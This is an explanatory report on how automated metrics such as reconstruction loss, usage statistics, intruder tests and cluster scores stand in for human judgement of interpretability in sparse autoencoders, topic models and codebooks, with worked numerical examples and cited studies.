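# Automated metrics as substitutes for human judgement of interpretability

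## The units being interpreted and the human tests being replaced

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms that a person can follow. Researchers usually split the network's internal activity, or the text it processes, into many small pieces, which this report calls units, and ask what each one stands for. A unit is interpretable if a person can look at it and tell what it responds to. Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers often replace their judgement with a proxy metric, a number computed without them. How well a proxy metric can replace human judgement depends on what the units are and what the human tests measured.

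### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Researchers can try to interpret a neuron by looking up the texts that make it fire, but these texts often have too little in common for a short description to cover them all. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

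Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated properties of text. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons. The model stores each property as a combination of many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many properties. A feature is a property that the model itself represents in this way.

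Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron that is either on or off. Each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on A or B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

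### Latents, clusters and codes

The most common remedy in recent work is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of activations for one token, **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(**x**) is the strength of that direction on this token, which is zero or positive. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding **x** accurately while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Some designs penalise the total strength. Others limit how many directions can be active at a time, as in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), where the limit is 32. The dictionary usually has many more directions than **x** has entries. Bricken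 and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 directions.

A latent is one direction learned by the SAE, together with its activation on each token. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the distinction between what the SAE learned and what the original model represents. The two may not match, so the distinction matters for judging metrics.

Clusters and topics divide up texts instead of activations. To make clusters, a researcher turns each text or word into a vector and groups the vectors that lie close together. A topic model assigns every word a probability under each of a fixed number of topics and describes each document as a mixture of topics. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) shows one topic from *New York Times* articles whose most probable words include "play", "film", "movie" and "theater". The model grouped these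 words based on which words occur together, without anyone supplying entertainment as a category.

Codebooks change the network itself. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) insert a library of fixed vectors, called codes, into a trained model's layers. At each step, the altered layer replaces its activations with the sum of the k codes most similar to them. The researchers then train the model further so that it can work through this bottleneck. If a code comes on mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", a reader may guess that it has to do with fire. Because a code is either on or off, the reader doesn't have to explain faint activations, which cause much of the trouble in interpreting latents.

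### One latent up close

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their best-known latent looks like this:

| | The Golden Gate Bridge latent |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Among the strongest examples | "the Golden Gate bridge was protected at all times by a vigilant"; "going to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset" |
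| Weaker examples | Other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, other monuments |

An explanation is a short description in words of what a unit responds to. For this latent, the explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge" fits strong activations almost perfectly and weak ones only loosely. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activation may represent low confidence or related ideas, that the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or that the explanation may be slightly wrong. They worry little about the weakest activations because the strongest ones have the most effect on what the model writes. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects to the name on the grounds that most of the time when this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

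Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens on which it was strongly active, but 25% of those on which it was barely active. The explanation a unit receives therefore depends on which examples the explainer sees. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain one latent twice. Given the examples that activated the latent most strongly, the model wrote about buffers, things that separate or shield. Given examples from the whole range of activation, it added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The latent seems to track a string of letters at least as much as an idea, which can't be seen from the strongest examples alone.

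### How people judge a unit

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives a practical reason for defining interpretability through people. Nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for most everyday categories, so a unit can't be checked against a formula, but an experimenter can test whether people can perform some task with the unit.

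In the most direct task, rating, a person sees an explanation next to a text that activates the unit, with the active tokens marked, and says how well they match. Paulo and colleagues gave their raters four options: the explanation is unrelated to the text, vaguely related, incomplete but present in the text, or a description of the tokens that activate. A latent's score was its average rating over at least five texts. This checks whether the explanation fits the places where the unit activates, but not whether the unit activates wherever the explanation fits. "Place names" would suit every top example of the bridge latent, and the rater would not find out if the latent did not activate on "Paris". A low rating is also ambiguous, since the unit may have no clear meaning or the explainer may have described a clear unit badly.

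Intruder tests avoid the second problem by dropping the explanation. Chang and colleagues introduced the word version for topics. A person sees a topic's five most probable words shuffled with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and tries to pick out the intruder. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" nearly everyone picks "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. The score measures whether the words belong together, but not whether the model assigns the topic to the right documents. Chang and colleagues tested that with a separate task, in which people read a document's title and opening sentences along with four topics and pick the topic that does not belong. Three of the topics are the ones the model ranks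 highest for the document, and the fourth is one it ranks low.

Paulo and Belrose adapted the idea to latents, whose meaning often depends on a whole phrase. Their test uses five short passages, four of which activate the latent and have the active tokens highlighted. The fifth activates other latents but not this one, and has randomly placed highlights so that highlighting alone does not identify it. Random guessing picks out the fifth passage 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth, or decile, of the latent's activations ranked by strength, and the latent's score is the average over deciles.

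A person can pass this test without putting the pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose count this as an advantage because they consider a latent interpretable if people grasp it intuitively. However, an intruder taken from unrelated text is easy to spot, so a good score doesn't show whether the latent represents "this bridge" or "San Francisco". And because the four passages share a decile, a latent that meant one thing when strong and another when weak could score well at every level. To detect such shifts, Paulo and Belrose also built a variant in which the intruder activates the latent at a different strength.

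The standard task for vision models comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended it to many networks. Participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that weakly activate it on the other. They then choose which of two new images in the middle activates the unit more strongly and say how confident they are. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Predicting how a unit responds to new images is closer to understanding it than approving a label is. The experimenter can make the question easy by choosing two images from the extreme ends of the activation range, or harder by choosing less extreme ones, which test more of what the unit does.

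The plain version also doesn't show whether people know which part of an image matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tests this by covering different patches of the same image and asking people which version still activates the unit strongly. All of these tasks concern what activates a unit, and none tests how the unit then affects the model's output. Feldhus and Kopf list that as a separate kind of human evaluation, in which people judge whether a unit's effect on the output agrees with its description.

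### Four statistics for comparing scores

Once people and a metric have both scored the same units, the usual summary is a correlation. Take five units, with average human ratings from 1 to 5, and two invented metrics:

| Unit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metric P | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 100 |
| Metric Q | 5 | 10 | 15 | 100 | 20 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The calculation multiplies each unit's distance from the average human rating by its distance from the average metric score, adds up the products, and divides by the largest total that scores with that much spread could produce. For metric P this is 200/250, or 0.8. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures only whether the order agrees. Both range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Metric P puts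 the units in exactly the human order, so its Spearman correlation is 1. Metric Q swaps the top two units, which lowers its Spearman correlation to 0.9 and its Pearson correlation to 0.48. The Pearson correlation falls further because a single extreme score affects it so strongly. A researcher who wants to rank units cares mostly about Spearman correlation.

Other scores concern whether the unit fires on a single text. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen activating text receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Suppose three activating texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-activating texts score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs, five are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.6 is wrong), so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5.

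Balanced accuracy scores yes-or-no answers by averaging the share of activating texts that a judge accepts and the share of non-activating texts that the judge rejects. This matters because most units are inactive on most texts. With 10 activating texts among 1,000, a judge who always answers "no" is right 99% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. A judge who accepts 8 of the 10 and wrongly accepts 99 of the other 990 is right 89.9% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 85%.

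### Too many units for people

The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has 33,554,432 latents. About 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million to interpret. One person spending a minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century, and such a brief look would not test whether a latent is interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses to cover 767 units, or about 170 per unit. At that rate, 12 million latents would require about two billion responses.

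Paulo and colleagues call manual interpretation infeasible at this scale. Researchers therefore use quantities that training already produces, measures of how similar a unit's examples are, and language models that write the explanations and then take the tests in place of people.

### Validity and reliability

In measurement theory, a substitute can fail by lacking either reliability or construct validity. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) defines reliability as agreement under the same conditions and construct validity as agreement with what the measure is meant to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as *SPHERE* (2025) points out. For example, counting the letters in each explanation would give the same answer every time but would not measure whether the explanation is true.

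*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several kinds of validity, including convergent validity (the measure correlates with other measures of the same thing) and predictive validity (it predicts related outcomes). *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds discriminant evidence, a lack of correlation with things that ought to be unrelated. For a proxy metric, convergent evidence would be a correlation with human scores on the same units. Predictive evidence would be that high-scoring units help someone do a real task, such as finding an unknown behaviour in a model. A metric can also fail by giving high scores to a system with nothing meaningful in it, and checking its agreement with people on ordinary units might never reveal this.

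Human scores are often only modestly reliable when each unit gets just a few trials. Someone guessing at random on five sentence-intruder sets will get two or more right about 26% of the time, at least double the score expected by chance. This noise limits how closely any metric can match human scores. If two rounds of human testing on the same units correlate at 0.64, even a metric that tracked the units' true quality perfectly would be expected to correlate with either round at only √0.64, or 0.8.

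## Reconstruction loss and usage balance, and the case for them

Training an SAE or a codebook yields two kinds of metrics with little extra work. Reconstruction loss is the error in rebuilding the original activations from the learned units. Usage-balance statistics, such as the share of units that never fire, describe how evenly the units are used. Neither requires a person or a language model to examine what a unit responds to. These metrics can substitute for human judgement only if learning to rebuild activations from a few units tends to produce meaningful units.

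### Why a sparse reconstruction might find the model's own parts

Suppose a language model builds each activation by adding up k feature directions from a large set. If a different set of k directions gave the same activation, subtracting one sum from the other would give zero, so some group of at most 2k directions would have to cancel. Directions that are nearly at right angles can't cancel unless there are many of them. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, in absolute value, between any two directions (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same line). No group of 2k or fewer directions can cancel if (2k − 1)μ < 1. With μ = 0.05, an activation made of ten directions can be written as a sum of ten or fewer directions in only one way.

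*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this result. When k times μ is small enough, the sparsest description is unique, and a penalty on total strength is enough to find the active directions. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately from a few directions would then be largely limited to the model's own directions. The theorem assumes noiseless activations and a dictionary that is already correct, whereas an SAE has to learn its dictionary. The condition is also strict: with 50 active directions, μ would have to stay below about 0.01. Still, the theorem gives a reason to expect sparse reconstruction to produce meaningful directions, and there is no similar reason to expect meaning from a measure such as explanation length.

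The numbers are also precise. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-4 and found that reconstruction error fell along a smooth power law as they used more computing power, so they could predict the results of large runs from small ones. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared three ways of measuring reconstruction across 610 SAEs and got nearly the same ranking from each, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97 in absolute value. Evaluating their SAEs took 150 to 200 GPU-hours, mostly for having a language model write and test explanations.

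Good reconstruction is most convincing as a minimum requirement. If an SAE reconstructs activations badly, it has lost part of what the model represents, however readable its latents are. Someone searching those latents for a dangerous behaviour could miss it if the SAE dropped the part that represents it.

### What the formulas measure

The basic quantity is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between an activation **x** and its reconstruction **x̂**:

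$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2$$

Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation **x̄**. Subtracting that ratio from 1 gives the explained variance:

$$\text{Explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

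A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

Both formulas weight a feature by how far it moves the activation. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error doesn't measure whether a given property is still predictable from the reconstruction. If the SAE drops a feature that barely moves the activation, the error increases only a little, even if that feature determines the next word.

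Loss recovered addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the language model and checking how well the model still predicts text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, define it as

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where each H is the model's average loss on the next token: H_orig with the original activations, H* with the reconstructions, and H₀ with the activations set to zero. If these losses were 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the score would be 7.6/8, or 95%.

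That 95% overstates how well the SAE works, because the baseline is a model with the layer's activations set to zero, which performs so badly that nearly anything looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula. But they estimated that, with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

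The remaining number is L0, the average count of active latents per token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0\big]\Big]$$

L0 counts a barely active latent the same as a strong one. Zhang and Wang therefore also report effective sparsity, the number of latents needed to reach 75% or 95% of a token's total activation. If five latents have strengths 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, L0 is 5, but the two strongest make up 80% of the total.

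### Ranking designs by the sparsity-fidelity curve

Reconstruction gets easier as more latents are active, so an error figure means little without its L0. Researchers usually fix the total number of latents, train each design at several levels of L0, plot error against L0, and prefer the design with the lower curve.

Gao and colleagues used this comparison to argue for TopK, a design that keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The older ReLU design penalises the total strength of the activations, which pushes all of them towards zero, including those that should be large. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower error than ReLU at the same L0 and about the same error as a third design, Gated. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing error between SAEs of different sizes, since a larger SAE can reach low error more easily.

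The curve became the default way to present a new design, and recent papers such as *Tree SAE* (2026) still report next-token loss and explained variance alongside other tests. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient". In their comparison, the design that did best on several other tests had slightly worse reconstruction than the others.

Zhang and Wang found that loss recovered was negatively correlated with auto-interpretation scores, which measure how well a language model predicts a latent's activity from its explanation. Across 246 SAEs from *SAEBench*, the Spearman correlation was −0.66, and among the smallest SAEs it was −0.88. L0 may account for part of this, because the SAEs ranged widely in sparsity and more active latents help reconstruction. Even so, choosing an SAE by loss recovered alone would tend to pick one with less predictable latents.

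### How a perfect reconstruction can explain nothing

Take a model with two features, whose directions are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). Turn both axes by 45 degrees to get u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = (−1, 1)/√2. Every activation is an exact sum of either pair:

| Features on the token | Activation | True directions | Rotated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | d₁ | 0.71 u₁ − 0.71 u₂ |
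| Second only | (0, 1) | d₂ | 0.71 u₁ + 0.71 u₂ |
| Both | (1, 1) | d₁ + d₂ | 1.41 u₁ |

The rotated directions have an MSE of 0, and their explained variance and loss recovered are both 1. Yet u₁ is active on all three tokens, so its firing gives no information about which feature is present. A layer's own neurons also score perfectly, since they are the activations, but the previous section showed how hard they can be to interpret. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the general point that if the strengths an SAE assigns are wrong, any explanation that relies on them is also wrong, whatever the reconstruction error.

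Counting active directions usually reveals the rotation. When only one feature is present, the true directions need one term and the rotated ones need two. When both features are present (the last row), the true directions need two terms and the rotated ones need only u₁. If tokens with both features outnumber tokens with only one, the rotated directions reconstruct perfectly and also have the lower L0. Sparsity therefore favours the true directions only if features mostly occur separately.

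Judging dictionaries by reconstruction and sparsity also fails at the sparse end. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could hold a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible point on the curve, without grouping any two texts together. Real dictionaries are nowhere near this limit, but the measure can favour the wrong dictionary well before it. In synthetic tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that when L0 is too low, an SAE with wrong latents reconstructs better than a correct one.

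### Feature absorption

Some features occur only alongside a more general one. For example, every time a model reads the word "short", it also reads a word that starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that this kind of hierarchy damages the SAE latent for the more general feature, an effect they named feature absorption.

1. An ideal SAE has one latent for "starts with S", with direction **s**, and one for "short", with direction **t**. On the word "short" both fire, and their sum **s** + **t** rebuilds the activation.
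2. Training can lower the sparsity cost by changing the second latent's direction from **t** to a mixture of **s** and **t**. That latent can now rebuild the activation for "short" by itself.
3. The "starts with S" latent is no longer needed on this word, so it stops firing there. It still fires on "snake" and "seven".
4. Reconstruction is as good as before, and "short" now takes one latent instead of two. If **s** and **t** are at right angles and each latent's direction has length 1, the total strength also falls, from 2 to about 1.41.

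Each training statistic has improved or stayed the same, but the latents have become harder to interpret. The general latent now stands for "starts with S, except in the word 'short'", and the specific latent carries part of a feature that its explanation would leave out.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four features. One was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. The researchers then let the second feature occur only when the first was present, keeping its overall frequency at 5%. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a sum of both features. The other two latents were unaffected. Absorption lowered the expected L0 from 0.40 to 0.35 without making reconstruction worse.

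They found the same thing in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's language model Gemma 2. In one SAE, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, and seems to be about the word "short" in any capitalisation.

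To check whether latent 1085 had taken over the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to find the direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 points only about a fifth as much in that direction as latent 6510 does. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on the words that activate it, so it adds a similar amount of the direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

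Absorption turned up in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve it. The rating task would not reveal it, because raters see only texts on which the latent fires and never the words starting with S that it misses. This matters most for safety uses, where a latent for deceptive behaviour might miss one kind of deception while looking right in every example.

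### Dead latents and uneven use

Usage-balance statistics address a simpler concern, that some of the dictionary may be unused. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in ten million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died, which made reconstruction substantially worse. They reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE by starting training with each latent's detecting direction aligned with the direction it writes, and by adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave.

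A dead latent can't be interpretable, so counting dead latents measures something relevant. But it covers very little, since a latent that fires once in ten million tokens counts as alive whether or not anyone can tell what it responds to. Researchers therefore also look at firing frequency, the share of tokens on which each latent is active. A latent that fires on half of all tokens is unlikely to stand for anything specific, and one that fires on only a handful gives an explainer too few examples.

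An SAE that uses its latents more evenly can be worse at reconstruction. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every latent has the same total activation and close to 1 when a few latents have nearly all of it. At an L0 of about 128, a TopK SAE had a Gini coefficient of 0.903, with 86% of all activation in a tenth of its latents. An alternative design had a coefficient of 0.670 and only about 3% dead latents, but explained somewhat less of the variance. Reconstruction therefore favours TopK and balance favours the alternative, but neither metric is enough to tell which SAE a person would find easier to read.

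### Codebook perplexity

For codebooks, the standard measure of balance is perplexity. If p_k is the share of all assignments that go to code k, out of K codes, then

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

The negated sum is the entropy of the code frequencies. Its exponential is an effective number of codes, which ranges from 1 when only one code is used to K when all K codes are equally common.

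| Use of four codes | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25%, each a different concept | 1.39 | 4 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10%, each a different concept | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25%, one concept split at random | 1.39 | 4 |

Perplexity is good for detecting collapse, a common failure in which the trained model uses only a few codes. But it is the same for the first and last rows, even though the four codes in the last row mean the same thing and which one appears is random. The second row has the lowest perplexity, although its codebook may be right for text in which one concept is far more common than the others.

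Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, used perplexity to help choose the size of a codebook that translates activations in a lower layer of a language model into those of a higher one. They tried five sizes on movie reviews with RoBERTa. They also removed the direction of the code assigned to each review's most influential word from that review's representation, and measured how often a small classifier still gave the right sentiment. Lower accuracy means the code mattered more.

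| Codes | Perplexity | Perplexity as share of codes | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.1 | 60.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.6 | 49.6% | 6.7% |
| 400 | 139.2 | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| 800 | 168.4 | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| 1,200 | 184.9 | 15.4% | 10.0% |

Garg and colleagues chose 400 codes as a balance, reasoning that a small codebook forces several concepts to share a code, while a large one leaves codes unused and may split concepts. But perplexity keeps rising with codebook size beyond 400, while the share keeps falling, so maximising perplexity would mean choosing 1,200 codes and maximising the share would mean choosing 50. Perplexity does grow more slowly at larger sizes, and going from 400 codes to 1,200 adds only about 46 effective codes. The removal test favours 400, but by less than a percentage point over 100 codes, and Garg and colleagues themselves call the differences in accuracy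 slight.

*DES-JEPA* (Math, Forstenhäusler and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a study outside language models, gives a clearer case of high perplexity with little detail in the individual codes. The researchers trained a codebook for sequences of events such as vehicle fault logs and hospital tests. Its 768 codes had a perplexity of about 500, and each of six kinds of synthetic data used at least 601 of them. Yet the researchers could recover the original event from its code only 2.5% to 12.7% of the time. They caution that high perplexity shows broad use of the codebook, not that every code can be decoded. The low accuracy doesn't prove the codes are meaningless, because up to 300 event types had to share them and a code may describe a pattern instead of a single event.

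Math and colleagues also trained directly for high perplexity. Codebooks like theirs can collapse to ten codes or fewer, so they added a term that rewards even use and replaced codes that stayed rare for too long. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens perplexity as evidence, since a high value may only show that the reward worked.

### Scoring the latents that carry the activation

Uneven use of latents also affects how to average scores over an SAE. The usual average gives every latent equal weight. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides problems in the latents that matter most, and they tested the claim on more than 600 SAEs from seven families.

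Their study starts from the idea that latents are supposed to be basic units for explaining what a model does, and derives five requirements from it: each latent should stand for one concept, no two should stand for the same concept, together they should cover everything the model represents, none should be dead, and only a few should be active at once. Reconstruction loss, the share of dead latents and L0 are proxies for the last three. The first two concern what latents mean, which training statistics don't measure.

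They define a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_j |f_j(\mathbf{x})|}$$

In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often account for 7.8% of activation, and in some SAEs more than 30%. If all latents contributed equally, ten out of 4,096 would account for about 0.24%. Activation tends to be more concentrated in sparser SAEs. Among SAEs for the small language model GPT-2, this held in 17 of 18 combinations of design and size, so lowering L0 may partly just move activation into a few dominant latents.

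To test whether dominant latents are interpretable, Zhang and Wang built DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). It ranks an SAE's latents by average dominance, leaves out those that fire in fewer than 80 text sequences, divides the rest into four equal groups and samples 20 latents from each. A language model sees the 20 sequences that activate a latent most strongly and writes an explanation of at most 15 words. It then answers 20 questions about the latent, in each of which it uses only the explanation to rank three new sequences with high, medium and low activation. The score is the share of questions with the whole order right, and random guessing would get one in six.

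The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small, but it appeared in 65% of SAEs and was statistically significant overall. It was not significant for two of the seven designs, Gated and JumpReLU, where the dominant latents scored slightly higher. Zhang and Wang suspect that the default settings left those SAEs with too many active latents. When they controlled sparsity on synthetic data, JumpReLU showed the gap most consistently.

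A dominant latent might also score lower because it fires in more contexts than a 15-word explanation can cover. But the gap remained when Zhang and Wang repeated the test on 28 SAEs with longer explanations, and when they separately compared latents that fire equally often.

For the typical SAE, then, equal weighting doesn't change the score much. The average over all four groups is about 63.5%, so even counting only the dominant quarter would lower it by less than two points. Comparisons between designs are more sensitive:

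| Design | All latents weighted equally | Most dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 63.1% | 59.2% |
| Standard ReLU | 61.3% | 60.5% |
| Gated | 59.5% | 60.8% |

The order reverses completely. These averages cover different language models and levels of sparsity, so neither column compares the designs fairly. But they do show that the choice of weights can determine which design appears more interpretable.

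Dominant latents are also more redundant. Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many redundant pairs as the average active latent.

One cause is a pattern the researchers call sharding, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for the model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way.

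Sharding doesn't worsen reconstruction or L0, since usually only one of the latents fires at a time, and it can reduce the number of dead latents by putting spare ones to use. An SAE can therefore score well on all three statistics while many of its latents duplicate one another, and finding the duplicates requires comparing the latents themselves.

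## Cluster quality scores and the case for them

Cluster quality scores are based on the texts or images that activate a unit, which reconstruction and usage statistics leave out. A researcher turns each example into an embedding, a vector placed so that similar items lie close together, and measures how close a unit's examples are to one another. Some scores also measure how far these examples are from everything else.

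### Similar examples as a sign of meaning

When people study the examples that activate a unit most strongly, they look for what the examples have in common. A neuron is easy to understand if its top pictures all show parrots, but not if it responds to both cellphones and rulers. Supporters of cluster scores conclude that similarity among the examples measures interpretability directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) defines monosemanticity, or having a single meaning, as the similarity between the inputs that activate a neuron. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar quantity called clarity, which is meant to capture how easily a person can see the examples' common theme.

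Like intruder tests, these scores need no explanation in words, so a bad explanation can't lower them. They need no list of expected concepts either, so a unit can score well even if it stands for something nobody thought to look for. They also take little compute, since everything after the embedding step is arithmetic.

### The silhouette score

The silhouette score applies to any set of items that someone has divided into clusters. For one item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

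$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If a text's distance is 2 from its own cluster and 5 from the nearest other cluster, its score is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. A score near 1 means the text is in a tight, well-separated cluster. If the distances were swapped, the score would be −0.6, a sign that the text belongs in the other cluster.

The score for a whole clustering depends on how the researcher averages the scores of individual texts. Suppose one cluster has 90 texts that each score 0.8, and another has 10 texts that each score 0.2. The average over texts is 0.74, but the average over clusters is 0.5. In *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024) made four clusters of 100 points each, two of which overlapped, and both averages were 0.623. When they added 5,000 points to a cluster that was well separated from the others, the average over points rose by 41%, although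 the two clusters still overlapped as much as before. The average over clusters hardly changed.

The average over points is the original definition and the only one in scikit-learn, the standard Python library for this work. The average over clusters is more informative for someone who wants to know how many units a person could read, because a small unit counts as much as a large one. This average needs careful sampling, since a random sample of points from a large dataset may contain few or no members of a small cluster. Pavlopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the same number of points from each cluster.

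### Topic coherence

For topics, the usual measure of quality is how often the most probable words occur near each other in a large collection of text, the reference corpus. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\ln P(w_i, w_j)}$$

Words that only ever appear together score 1, words that appear together as often as chance predicts score 0, and the score approaches −1 for words that almost never meet. The topic's coherence is the sum or average over all pairs of its top words. For example, take a corpus of 10,000 short passages in which "storm" appears in 200, "hurricane" in 100 and "band" in 500:

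| Pair | Passages with both, by chance | Passages with both, observed | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm, hurricane | 2 | 80 | 0.76 |
| storm, band | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| hurricane, band | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The three-word topic averages 0.25, and dropping "band" would raise it to 0.76.

NPMI measures whether words occur together, so a topic can score well even when readers can't see what connects its words. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from models trained on Wikipedia. The topic "album, band, music, song, released" scored 0.285, while "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" scored 0.456, although far fewer people could name it. Technical words tend to appear in few places and close together, which raises their score.

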